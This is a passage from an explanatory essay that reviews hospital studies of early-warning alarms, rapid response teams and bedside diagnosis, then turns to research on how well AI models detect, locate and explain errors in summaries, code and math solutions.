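Even so, most patients staff worried about did not go to intensive care. The risk of a transfer was 0.15 percent per patient-day overall, 2.6 percent after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 percent after a 4, which is 38 times the overall risk. A high score without a transfer wasn't necessarily a false alarm, since staff can treat a real deterioration on the ward.

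These results have two limitations. A nurse's worry can help cause the event it predicts, because a worried nurse calls a clinician, who may then decide on a transfer. The reviewers also examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the data omit any deterioration that a nurse missed and that passed without a serious event.

The study is good evidence that nurses can detect deterioration. It doesn't show whether they could have explained it, because they gave a number and no reason. Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they can't separate conscious analysis from intuition. Some of the nurses who wrote a 4 may have had a firm and correct diagnosis in mind.

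### What lies behind emergency calls

Staff can be right to call for help for many different reasons. In *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, Beitler, Link and colleagues (2011) analyzed 855 calls at Bellevue Hospital in New York, 85 percent of them from nurses. Staff could give more than one reason per call. The most common, given in 46.8 percent of calls, was "staff worried", meaning they judged that the patient didn't look right. In 43 percent of calls, staff cited none of the hospital's vital-sign criteria.

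The final diagnoses varied widely. Seizures accounted for 14.0 percent of the calls, severe sepsis for 11.9 percent, abnormal heart rhythms for 9.7 percent, pneumonia for 7.7 percent, low blood sugar for 4.0 percent and opiate overdose for 2.5 percent. A team that always guessed "seizure" would be right about one time in seven. This spread leaves about 4 bits of uncertainty before anyone examines the patient, twice as much as the four equally likely faults in the rejected email.

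The cause remained unknown in only 1.6 percent of calls. But the researchers took the diagnoses from patients' charts after discharge, when doctors had seen test results and how the illness developed, so the figure doesn't show how often the team was in doubt at the bedside.

Worry is seldom the only reason staff give for calling a medical emergency team. *Medical Emergency Team syndromes and an approach to their management* (Jones, Duke and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 400 calls at a hospital in Melbourne, and only 23 listed "staff worried" as the sole reason. The others listed at least one physical criterion, most often low oxygen, low blood pressure or an altered level of consciousness. Staff at Bellevue may have cited worry so often partly because the hospital had repeatedly encouraged them to call on the basis of clinical judgment.

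In Melbourne, three kinds of illness accounted for 53 percent of the triggers: infections, abnormal heart rhythms, and heart failure or fluid on the lungs. A team that knows this has a useful first guess, just as an assistant does if it knows that most of its rejected drafts are too long. But the team recorded no provisional diagnosis for 61 of the 531 triggers (11 percent). Jones and colleagues proposed minimum standards for handling a call, the first of which was to determine the cause.

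### How often the diagnosis is wrong or disputed

A diagnosis in the chart may also be wrong. At 29 academic medical centers in the United States, researchers took a random sample of 2,428 medical patients who had died or gone to intensive care in 2019. Two trained clinicians reviewed each record. They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23 percent of the patients, and judged that it had contributed to harm in about 18 percent of all patients. Among the patients who died, they judged that an error had contributed to the death in 6.6 percent. The most room for improvement was in assessing patients and in choosing and interpreting tests. Ahmed and Niven write in *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* that sepsis was the diagnosis most associated with error.

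These patients had all become very ill, so the rate doesn't apply to hospital patients in general, as Schnipper, one of the researchers, noted in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports a lower rate. Reviewers found errors in 52 of 347 general medical patients at five Swiss hospitals, or 15 percent. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, whereas an engineer isolating a fault usually works from a list that includes it.

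Neither rate exactly measures how often staff fail to explain a problem they have noticed. Some of the errors may have happened before anyone noticed the patient getting worse, and may even have caused the decline. The reviewers also had the whole record, and a diagnosis can look more obvious once the outcome is known.

Disagreement between doctors is another sign that a cause is hard to find. In *Inter-clinician diagnostic agreement of shock etiology*, Janczewski, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 7,302 intensive care patients with shock, a condition in which the organs don't get enough blood. Doctors can usually see that a patient is in shock, but the treatment depends on the cause, such as an infection (septic shock), a failing heart (cardiogenic shock) or blood loss. They used software to search clinicians' notes for nine labels and compared those that different clinicians had used for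 the same patient on the same day. In 18.2 percent of patients, the clinicians never fully agreed during the first days of shock.

Patients whose clinicians never agreed died more often, but they also differed in other ways:

| | Never fully agreed | Fully agreed on at least one day |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 41.5% | 27.6% |
| Very high organ-failure score (over 15) | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Heavy burden of other illnesses | 39.1% | 31.6% |
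| Notes mention septic shock | 83.4% | 64.6% |
| Notes mention cardiogenic shock | 52.6% | 23.2% |

The patients in the left-hand column were sicker to begin with, and the researchers compared the death rates without adjusting for this, so the difference doesn't show that disagreement caused any deaths. A severe, confusing illness could cause both the disagreement and the death. Timing could also matter, because clinicians had fewer days to reach agreement about a patient who died on the first day.

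Many of these patients may also have had more than one kind of shock. The percentages in the left-hand column imply that at least 36 percent had notes mentioning both septic and cardiogenic shock. If one doctor wrote "septic" and another wrote "septic and cardiogenic", the researchers' measure would score their similarity at 0.71, where 1 is full agreement, even if the second doctor had only added a detail. Two doctors who both wrote that the cause was unclear would count as agreeing fully, because the measure compares the words clinicians used and doesn't assess whether they were right.

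Janczewski and colleagues suggest that disagreement may delay the right treatment, which is plausible. To test this, researchers would have to compare equally sick patients with the same underlying causes, or help some clinicians reach agreement and see whether their patients did better.

### Warning models trained on specific causes

Knowing what causes problems can also help in noticing them, as a study of 8,111 admissions to a cardiac ward at the University of Virginia Hospital shows. In 457 of these admissions, the patient went to intensive care because of deterioration. Clinicians read the charts for the 48 hours before and after each transfer and assigned the transfer one or more of seven reasons, such as unstable breathing, infection, worsening heart failure or bleeding.

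The researchers then compared three ways of predicting a transfer within the next 12 hours: Britain's National Early Warning Score as it stands, one general model trained on all the transfers, and seven models each trained on transfers for a single reason. The trained models could use laboratory tests and continuous heart monitoring as well as vital signs. The researchers tested how well each method identified transfers for each of the seven reasons. The average ROC area was 0.63 for the standard score, 0.72 for the general model and 0.78 for the models of specific causes.

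The specific models did better because different illnesses have different warning signs. Low blood sodium came before transfers for heart failure but not before transfers for any other reason. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, strongly predicted transfers for bleeding but did not help predict those caused by poor blood flow to the heart muscle. A model trained on all transfers together averages over these patterns, so it gives little weight to a sign that matters greatly for only one illness. The model for bleeding had an ROC area of 0.78 for transfers due to bleeding, but no more than 0.6 for transfers for any other reason.

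The comparison between 0.72 and 0.78 is the most informative because both models were trained on the same ward, whereas the standard score used less information and was not trained on these patients. Even this smaller gap may overstate the practical benefit, because the averages give rare and common causes equal weight. The general model did about as well as the specialized ones for the two most common causes, infection and unstable breathing. The specialized models' advantage came mainly from less common causes, which a general model can neglect without losing much overall accuracy.

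Clinicians had to know the causes of past transfers to train the models, but the models can raise an alarm before anyone knows what is wrong with a new patient. The alarm might even help doctors find the cause, because they could check for bleeding first if it came from the bleeding model. The researchers favored running all seven models at once and showing doctors a summary, but they had not tried this at the bedside. Seven models could also produce more false alarms than one.

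### Choosing a treatment after an alarm

According to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, developers of early warning scores originally meant them to alert skilled clinicians, who would then decide what to do. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model could also help with that decision. They started with 3,995 hospital stays in which a widely studied warning score had put a ward patient in its highest-risk group. Expert reviewers judged that 2,480 of these (62 percent) involved a true deterioration. The rest were false alarms, caused for instance by a patient's heart rate rising as they got out of bed.

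For each true deterioration, the reviewers used the full record, including later test results, to decide which treatments were lifesaving. Pulick and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict those treatments from the data recorded by the time of the alarm, then tested the models at a health system that had supplied no training data. The table gives the average ROC area across the models for six of the ten treatments. The last column shows how many of the patients who needed a treatment had received it before the alarm.

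| Treatment | ROC area | Already given before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | 0.87 | 78% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.82 | 38% |
| Antibiotics and similar drugs | 0.79 | 72% |
| Rapid intravenous fluids | 0.72 | 46% |
| Drugs that support blood pressure and the heart | 0.67 | 12% |
| Drugs that prevent clotting | 0.66 | 69% |

All these patients had set off the same alarm, but some of their treatments were much harder to predict than others. Pulick and colleagues think this depends largely on what the record contains. It includes heart rate, and a change in heart rate often shows that a patient needs a drug for an abnormal rhythm. The need for diuretics, which remove excess fluid, may show up on a chest X-ray or a physical examination. The models had neither, and as with engineers' sensors, better analysis can't recover information that wasn't recorded. The models'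 ROC area for diuretics was only 0.70.

The last column suggests that doctors often acted before the alarm. Most patients who needed antibiotics had already received them, so for them a recommendation would mainly confirm the doctors' judgment. Only 12 percent of those who needed drugs to support their blood pressure or heart had already received them. A timely recommendation could be more useful for these drugs, but they were also among the treatments the models predicted worst.

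These models can suggest a treatment without naming an illness, but they still depend on diagnosis because they learned from experts who had worked out which treatments addressed the underlying cause. Pulick and colleagues argue that a model trained only on the treatments patients received would learn to copy existing practice, including its mistakes. They haven't yet shown that doctors who see the recommendations treat patients better.

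### Acting before the cause is known

For *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, Nemeckova, Conner and Steven (2026) interviewed 26 nurses at two hospitals in northeast England about how they recognize sepsis. The nurses said that in an emergency they stabilized the patient first and looked for the cause afterwards. One recalled that there was "no space for analysing the recognition of sepsis".

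This was only one of four approaches, and it was never a nurse's main one. When the signs were clear, nurses compared them with a protocol. When several causes were plausible, they ruled them out one by one with urine samples, blood tests or X-rays. When the signs were confusing, they used treatment as a test. One nurse described checking whether a patient who seemed short of fluid had responded to fluids. If the patient's heart keeps racing afterwards, a lack of fluid is less likely to be the cause. Treating a patient before the cause is known can therefore help staff reach a diagnosis, provided that somebody watches the response.

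Nurses didn't always change their approach when they were unsure. One said she would follow the Sepsis Six, a standard set of tests and treatments, even if she wasn't "entirely sure what is causing it". The interviews can't show which approach works best, because Nemeckova and colleagues didn't check how often the nurses' suspicions of sepsis were correct. Most of the nurses also worked in intensive care, where they have constant monitoring and quick test results that ward nurses may lack.

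In the Bellevue records, the rapid response team gave treatments that suit many different illnesses more often than treatments for a specific problem. It gave oxygen in 63 percent of its calls and intravenous fluids in 29 percent, compared with sugar in 7 percent and naloxone, which reverses an opiate overdose, in 3 percent. Oxygen can support a patient while the team looks for the cause, but it won't correct low blood sugar.

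## Hospital trials of alarms and of faster diagnosis

Patients who set off an alarm are sicker than other patients, so records of ordinary care can't show whether the alarm helps. To find out, researchers have to give the alarm to some staff and not to others.

### Paging the charge nurse in St. Louis

In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested an automatic alert on eight general medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Their program used 36 kinds of information from the electronic record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and how these had changed over the past 24 hours. It recalculated each patient's risk of needing intensive care whenever new data arrived, and produced an alert if the risk passed a threshold. The researchers matched the wards into four pairs with similar alert rates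 and randomly picked one ward from each pair to have its alerts sent to the charge nurse's pager. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked much worse. On the other four wards, the computer stored the alerts without sending them.

The alerts identified patients at high risk. The 2,353 patients with an alert were 5.3 times as likely as other patients to go to intensive care (15.2 percent against 2.9 percent) and 8.9 times as likely to die (10.4 percent against 1.2 percent). Alerts typically came about a day before a transfer to intensive care, which left time to act. But paging the nurse about an alert did not clearly change what happened to patients.

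| Patients with an alert | Nurse paged (1,194 patients) | Alert withheld (1,159 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Median hospital stay | 7.1 days | 6.9 days |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If we treat the patients as independent, the death rates are compatible with a range from about two fewer deaths per 100 alerted patients to three more. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

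Bailey and colleagues offer several explanations. They had not tied the alert to a specific treatment known to work. They hadn't checked whether the charge nurses phoned the doctors, or whether the calls changed anyone's care. About 85 percent of alerted patients never went to intensive care, and with so many apparent false alarms, nurses may have started to ignore the pager. Nurses may also have learned nothing new from the alert, since it relied mostly on vital signs that ward staff had recorded.

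If nobody acted on the page, we can learn little from the trial about what a good response could achieve. If nurses and doctors did act but didn't know what to treat, they needed a diagnosis as well as the page.

### Sending the same alert to a team that can treat

The St. Louis group then tested whether a stronger response would help. In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the alert went to the nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, who had to respond within 20 minutes. The team also included a doctor in training and a respiratory therapist. Its checklist covered goals of care, drugs, diagnostic tests, and supportive treatment such as oxygen and fluids. This time, the computer randomly assigned individual patients, 286 to the team and 285 to usual care.

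The results were again almost the same in both groups. In the alerted group, 17.8 percent of patients went to intensive care and 7.3 percent died, compared with 18.2 and 7.7 percent under usual care. The average stay was 8.4 days in the alerted group and 9.4 days under usual care.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that an alarm works as long as it reaches people who can examine and treat the patient. Only 43 patients died, and the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds of death to an increase of about three-quarters. The usual-care patients also had access to the same team, so the alert could help only by catching what ward staff had missed. Ward staff called the team for 16.5 percent of the usual-care patients within a day of the hidden alert, and calls from these wards had more than tripled since 2009.

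Some of the care did change. Team nurses phoned the patient's own doctor in 29 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent under usual care. Fewer patients in the alerted group started new antibiotics (32 percent against 43 percent), and Kollef and colleagues couldn't explain why. The team may have ruled out infections that other doctors would have treated just in case, or it may have missed some. Kollef and colleagues did not report how often doctors in either group made the right diagnosis.

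### A score built from nurses' record-keeping

A much larger trial had a more encouraging result. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a score that detects nurses' concern from how they keep records. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly chose half the units to see the score.

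Every hour, the CONCERN system analyzes the past 24 hours of a patient's record for signs that nurses are doing more than the rules require. The supplement to the published version of *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025) gives two examples. A nurse might check a patient's vital signs every two hours on a ward where the policy is every six, or withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually around 90. The system also checks whether nurses are recording things at unusual times. It estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon.

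The icon doesn't name an illness, but staff can open a screen that shows which factors raised the score, how the score has changed over up to three days, and the clinical data behind each factor. For example, a doctor might learn that nurses have been measuring a patient's blood pressure unusually often and then look at the readings. The screen directs the doctor to part of the record but doesn't explain what is wrong with the patient.

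The main results were as follows. The counts are for hospital stays in which the event was the first bad outcome.

| | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | no clear difference |

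Average stays were also shorter, at 6.6 days compared with 7.2. The death rate was 0.55 percent with the score and 0.95 percent without it, or one death avoided for about every 250 patients, according to NEJM Clinician. Death rates were low partly because the trial excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

The researchers counted each stay only under its first bad outcome, which makes the result harder to interpret. For example, a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later counts as a transfer. More patients in the score group had such transfers, which would lower its count of deaths even if the score prevented no deaths. But the extra transfers amount to about 0.18 percent of stays, while the gap in deaths is 0.40 percent, so they can't account for all of it. Comparing all deaths, including those after a transfer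 or sepsis, would be a stronger test.

Patients also moved between units that showed the score and units that didn't. Rossetti and colleagues assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units and the score group nine, and its patients had slightly more chronic illness. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but with only 74 units, other differences may have remained.

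### What staff did with the score

Both groups had the same hospital policies on calling for help, and the trial did not prescribe a response to a yellow or red icon. The rise in transfers to intensive care is the clearest sign that staff acted on the score. In the St. Louis trials, a drop in transfers would have counted as success, but in this trial a rise accompanied fewer deaths. A transfer can mean that earlier treatment failed or that someone recognized the danger in time.

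Follow-up studies listed on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page suggest the second. Among 54 patients who developed sepsis and whose score had changed before an unplanned transfer, those transferred sooner after the score rose were less likely to die, and all of those transferred more than 36 hours afterwards died. But staff chose when to transfer each patient, and those they transferred late may have differed in other ways. In another study of 1,013 stays with unplanned transfers, mortality was lower among patients from wards that showed the score. That would also happen if the score led staff to transfer patients who were less ill, since including them lowers the average death rate.

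The benefit may have come from sharing information that some of the staff already had. Nurses' worry is often accurate but hard to put into words, and the icon showed it to every nurse and doctor caring for the patient. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021), which describes how the researchers developed the model, contrasts its signals with the vital-sign thresholds that clinicians already use. In St. Louis, the pager gave a nurse a risk estimate based largely on the ward's own vital signs. This difference could explain why one alarm helped and the other didn't, but the trials also differed in their patients, staff training and length of warning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

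### Emergency teams and automatic notification

Hospitals can also improve the response without changing the alarm much. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team for deteriorating patients and 11 to carry on as usual. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams, against 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

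The teams often had no chance to help, because they visited only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* recounts other explanations from the MERIT investigators, including that the trial was too small and that cardiac arrest teams in the comparison hospitals often acted as emergency teams anyway. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that the hospital it studied, where it found a benefit, made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients after a year of preparation. The MERIT hospitals had four months to prepare.

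A later analysis of the MERIT data, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found that serious events were less common where a larger share of calls came early. It defined early calls as those not associated with a cardiac arrest or death. This definition partly guarantees the result, because a hospital with fewer arrests will have fewer late calls and so a larger share of early ones.

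A smaller study removed the need for a nurse to decide to call. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) tested monitors on two wards at a British hospital. The monitors calculated each patient's early warning score and automatically paged ward nurses and the rapid response team when it became abnormal. A typical message gave the bed number and the rise in the score, for example from 5 to 9, but no diagnosis.

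The researchers compared 2,139 patients before the change with 2,263 afterwards. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524. The share that led to antibiotics rose from 47 to 61 percent, and the share that led to drugs that open the airways rose from 23 to 33 percent. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, or from 8.1 to 6.5 percent of patients, and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2.

We would expect this if a bare alarm helps once it reaches people who can treat the patient. But the study had no comparison group during the main period of change, so the improvement may have had other causes. In the MERIT trial, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell across the hospitals with and without new teams. In the British study, the number of notified patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135, which may have reduced the number of recorded cardiac arrests. Severe sepsis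 fell from 21 cases to one, a drop so large that staff may have changed how they recorded it.

Other evidence on stronger responses is mixed. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* reports that a nurse-led outreach service reduced hospital deaths in a randomized trial. The service gave ward staff education and practical help 24 hours a day. The review also reports that the Cochrane Collaboration found only this trial and MERIT eligible, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

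### Better diagnosis with handheld ultrasound

The Marseille study came closer to isolating the effect of diagnosis, because every patient had already prompted an emergency call. Zieleskiewicz, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Bedside POCUS during ward emergencies is associated with improved diagnosis and outcome*, studied 165 ward patients whose breathing or circulation was failing. Two teams took emergency calls on alternate days. One carried a handheld ultrasound device and followed a protocol for examining the heart, lungs and sometimes the leg veins. The other relied on the usual examination and tests.

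Each team chose a diagnosis from a prepared list at the bedside. Doctors who didn't know that diagnosis, or which team had made it, later used the full record to determine the cause or causes. The bedside diagnosis counted as adequate if it matched at least one of them.

| | With ultrasound (83 patients) | Without ultrasound (82 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate immediate diagnosis | 94% | 80% |
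| Appropriate treatment on the ward | 93% | 88% |
| Median time to diagnosis | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median time to first treatment | 15 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Died in hospital, all patients | 17% | 35% |
| Died in hospital, matched patients | 29% | 34% |

Nearly all of the improvement in diagnosis was in patients with breathing problems, for whom accuracy rose from 75 to 93 percent. In patients with failing circulation, both teams made the correct diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time.

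The large difference in deaths among all patients is not reliable evidence that ultrasound saved lives, because the patients seen without it were sicker on arrival. Of these patients, 27 percent had mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, compared with 10 percent of the others, and they were receiving more oxygen. When the researchers matched patients on eight characteristics, including severity of illness, the difference in deaths became small enough that chance could easily explain it. Matching left only 42 patients in the ultrasound group, so the comparison could have missed a real benefit. The improvement in diagnosis remained after matching, at 93 percent with ultrasound and 78 percent without.

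Alternating the teams by day gave each a similar mix of emergencies, but it meant the same team always had the ultrasound. If that team was better or faster for other reasons, the results would make the device look more effective than it was. Zieleskiewicz and colleagues note that many different doctors staffed both teams, which makes this less likely. They also can't separate the effect of the device from that of the treatment protocol that came with it. The protocol may explain part of the 19-minute difference in treatment time, since the teams reached a diagnosis almost equally fast. Doctors who could see the problem on a screen may also have been more willing to act on their diagnosis.

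Doctors can treat a patient appropriately without the right diagnosis by treating several possible causes at once. The team without ultrasound made an adequate diagnosis in 66 patients but gave appropriate treatment to 72, so at least six patients received appropriate treatment without an adequate diagnosis. That team gave more treatments per patient than the team with ultrasound, including antibiotics (52 percent against 34) and drugs to raise blood pressure (35 percent against 8), although its patients may also have needed more.

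Better diagnosis could therefore save only a limited number of lives by changing treatment. If five more patients in every 100 receive appropriate treatment, and this saves half of those five, the death rate falls by 2.5 percentage points, which a study of 165 patients would almost certainly fail to detect. Zieleskiewicz and colleagues also describe a trial of ultrasound for emergency patients with low blood pressure, in which outcomes did not improve. Treatment was similar in both groups, so any improvement in diagnosis could hardly have changed survival.

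### What has to follow an alarm

One explanation for these results is that an alarm helps only if it brings someone who can find the cause or prompts a response that works for most causes. The table compares death rates in the alarm and emergency team studies.

| Study | Who received the alarm or call | Deaths with the change | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Charge nurse | 10.6% of alerted patients | 10.1% |
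| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response team | 7.3% of alerted patients | 7.7% |
| Rossetti and colleagues | All nurses and doctors on the unit | 0.55% of stays | 0.95% |
| MERIT study investigators | New emergency team | 1.06 unexpected deaths per 1,000 admissions | 1.18 |
| Subbe and colleagues | Ward nurses and rapid response team | 6.5% of patients | 8.1% |

The first St. Louis trial fits the explanation, since a charge nurse can't order most treatments and may not have reached anyone who could. CONCERN fits it too, because doctors saw the score and staff moved more patients to intensive care, where patients get close monitoring and support for failing organs whatever their illness. The British study fits because the team received the page directly and gave more treatment.

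The second St. Louis trial doesn't fit this explanation well. Its alerts reached a team that could examine patients, order tests and give oxygen or fluids, yet they had no clear effect on deaths. The trial was too small to refute the explanation, but its supporters would have hoped for a better result. MERIT is less of a problem for the explanation because staff often didn't call the team.

The explanation is also easy to fit to results after the fact. Every hospital has doctors who can diagnose, so one can always credit a successful alarm to reaching one of them and blame a failed alarm on a poor response. The idea that an alarm helps when it gives staff new information explains most of the same results, as well as the result of the second St. Louis trial, where ward staff were already calling the team about many of the patients.

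It is also uncertain whether alarms help in general. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review that pools randomized trials, found no clear effect of any monitoring strategy on transfers to intensive care. Across three trials of rule-based alarms, the odds of cardiac arrest were only 6 percent lower with the alarms, with a margin of error from 23 percent lower to 14 percent higher.

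None of these studies varied the alarm and the diagnosis separately. The alarm trials left diagnosis to whoever responded and didn't report how often it was right, while everyone in the Marseille study had already raised an alarm. A trial could separate their effects by randomly assigning patients to four groups: usual care, an alarm, diagnostic help such as routine ultrasound, or both. It would also record the first diagnosis and the first treatment, to show whether patients did better because staff found the cause or because they gave broad support sooner.

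Such a trial would need about 3,200 high-risk patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 8 percent between any two groups. The first St. Louis trial found 2,353 such patients on eight wards in nearly a year.

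## Tests of whether AI models can detect, locate and explain errors

The hospital trials couldn't separate the value of an alarm from the value of a diagnosis. This is easier with AI models, because researchers can show a model work with a known error and ask separately whether the work is wrong, where and why.

Suppose an £80 item rises in price by 25 percent, and the shop then takes 20 percent off. A faulty solution works out the final price like this:

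1. The price goes up 25 percent and then down 20 percent.
2. Overall, it goes up 25 − 20 = 5 percent.
3. Five percent of £80 is £4.
4. The item costs £84.

The right answer is £80. A test can check whether a model recognises that the solution is wrong, finds the first wrong step (step 2), and explains the error. Step 2 is wrong because the discount applies to the raised price of £100, so it takes off £20, not £16. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2, so it is debatable whether they are errors too. Most tests avoid this problem by requiring only the first error.

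A model can pass the first test without reading the steps by solving the problem itself, getting £80, and rejecting any other answer. But this shortcut misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, such as a student writing "the price went up and came back down, so it is still £80".

### The gap between judging and criticizing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much better a model is at telling good answers from bad than at stating the flaw. They trained language models to summarize what a passage says about a topic, judge whether a summary has a flaw, and write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks together, so it could draw on the same knowledge for judging and criticizing.

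To compare the model's ability to judge answers with its ability to criticize them, the researchers had it write two answers to the same question and used each ability to choose between them. For judging, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For criticizing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people assessed whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer that was less flawed according to those assessments. The discrimination-critique gap is the difference in quality between the two sets of chosen answers.

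Suppose a model produces both the £80 and £84 solutions. If it rates the £84 solution as more likely to be flawed but criticizes it only for showing too little working, it succeeds at judging and fails at criticizing.

On summaries, the models were better at judging than at criticizing. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap stayed about the same because their judging improved too. Among the artificial tasks, the models were also better at judging on logic puzzles, but the reverse was true for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. The method slightly favors criticizing, since a model can guess at a flaw and rely on a person to check the guess.

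Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap on summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't put into words. They also point out that a model might mark a summary down because it recognizes the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, in which case it would have no unstated knowledge of what is wrong with the summary. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for 2026 models, so we don't know whether this gap has closed.

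### Critics that find real bugs and invent others

OpenAI later trained a critic for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Raters could then check whether a critique identified that bug. This comes closer to testing explanation than the summary experiment did, because the contractors had recorded the fault in advance.

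The critic, CriticGPT, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

However, both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to identify the real bug and to invent one. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone.

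The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The 24 percent figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference reflects its ability to notice bad answers as well as to explain them. A confident critique may also have persuaded some people to lower a rating that was fair.

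All of the code was fairly short. McAleese and colleagues note that a real bug can be spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and they didn't test such bugs.

There seem to be no 2026 scores on this test either, but newer models face the same trade-off when they review scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared twelve models as critics of papers from Nature-family journals. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a precision of 71 to 76 percent, meaning that about three-quarters of their criticisms were good. Their recall, the share of the known problems that they raised, was only 38 to 39 percent. A newer model isn't always more thorough, since recall fell from 38 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro to 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reviewing a scientific paper is much harder than checking a short program, so these figures don't show how good current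 models are at finding bugs.

### Finding the first wrong step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested localization with 3,400 model-written solutions to math problems, from schoolwork to Olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and the model under test has to do the same. If it is right on a share a of the faulty solutions, where it must name the exact step, and a share b of the correct ones, its score is

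2ab / (a + b).

This formula lowers the score of a model that does well on only one kind of solution. A model that calls every solution correct has a b of 100 percent but an a of zero, so it scores zero. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives a less extreme case from the schoolwork problems. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, recognized 98 percent of the correct solutions but found the exact error in only 46 percent of the faulty ones, for a score of about 63. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures were 79 and 81 percent, for a score of about 80.

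Zheng and colleagues also found faulty steps in some solutions that ended with the right answer, from 3.5 percent of them for schoolwork to 51.8 percent for the hardest problems. Checking the final answer therefore becomes a worse test of the reasoning as problems get harder.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran newer models on ProcessBench and built a similar test with 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The newer models' scores are from runs with extended thinking, which let the models reason at length before answering.

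| Model | Math (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (tested in 2024) | 61.9 | not tested |
| o1-mini (tested in 2024) | 87.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |

In math, the gap has largely closed. In 2024, only a specialized reasoning model could find the first error at this level, but several general-purpose models can now do it. The table doesn't show that they are worse than o1-mini, because the two teams ran the test differently. Llama 3.3 70B, which both teams tested, scored 58.0 in one study and 52.6 in the other. Some of the remaining errors may be cases where the label itself is disputable. Even among the faulty solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept for the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed on the location of the first error less than half the time.

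In science and logic, the gap was still wide for these models, although later ones may do better. The results can also be used to compare noticing and locating directly. Sun and colleagues report how often models, with extended thinking off, objected to a step before the first real error in a faulty solution, and how often they passed over that error. The table below is derived from those figures.

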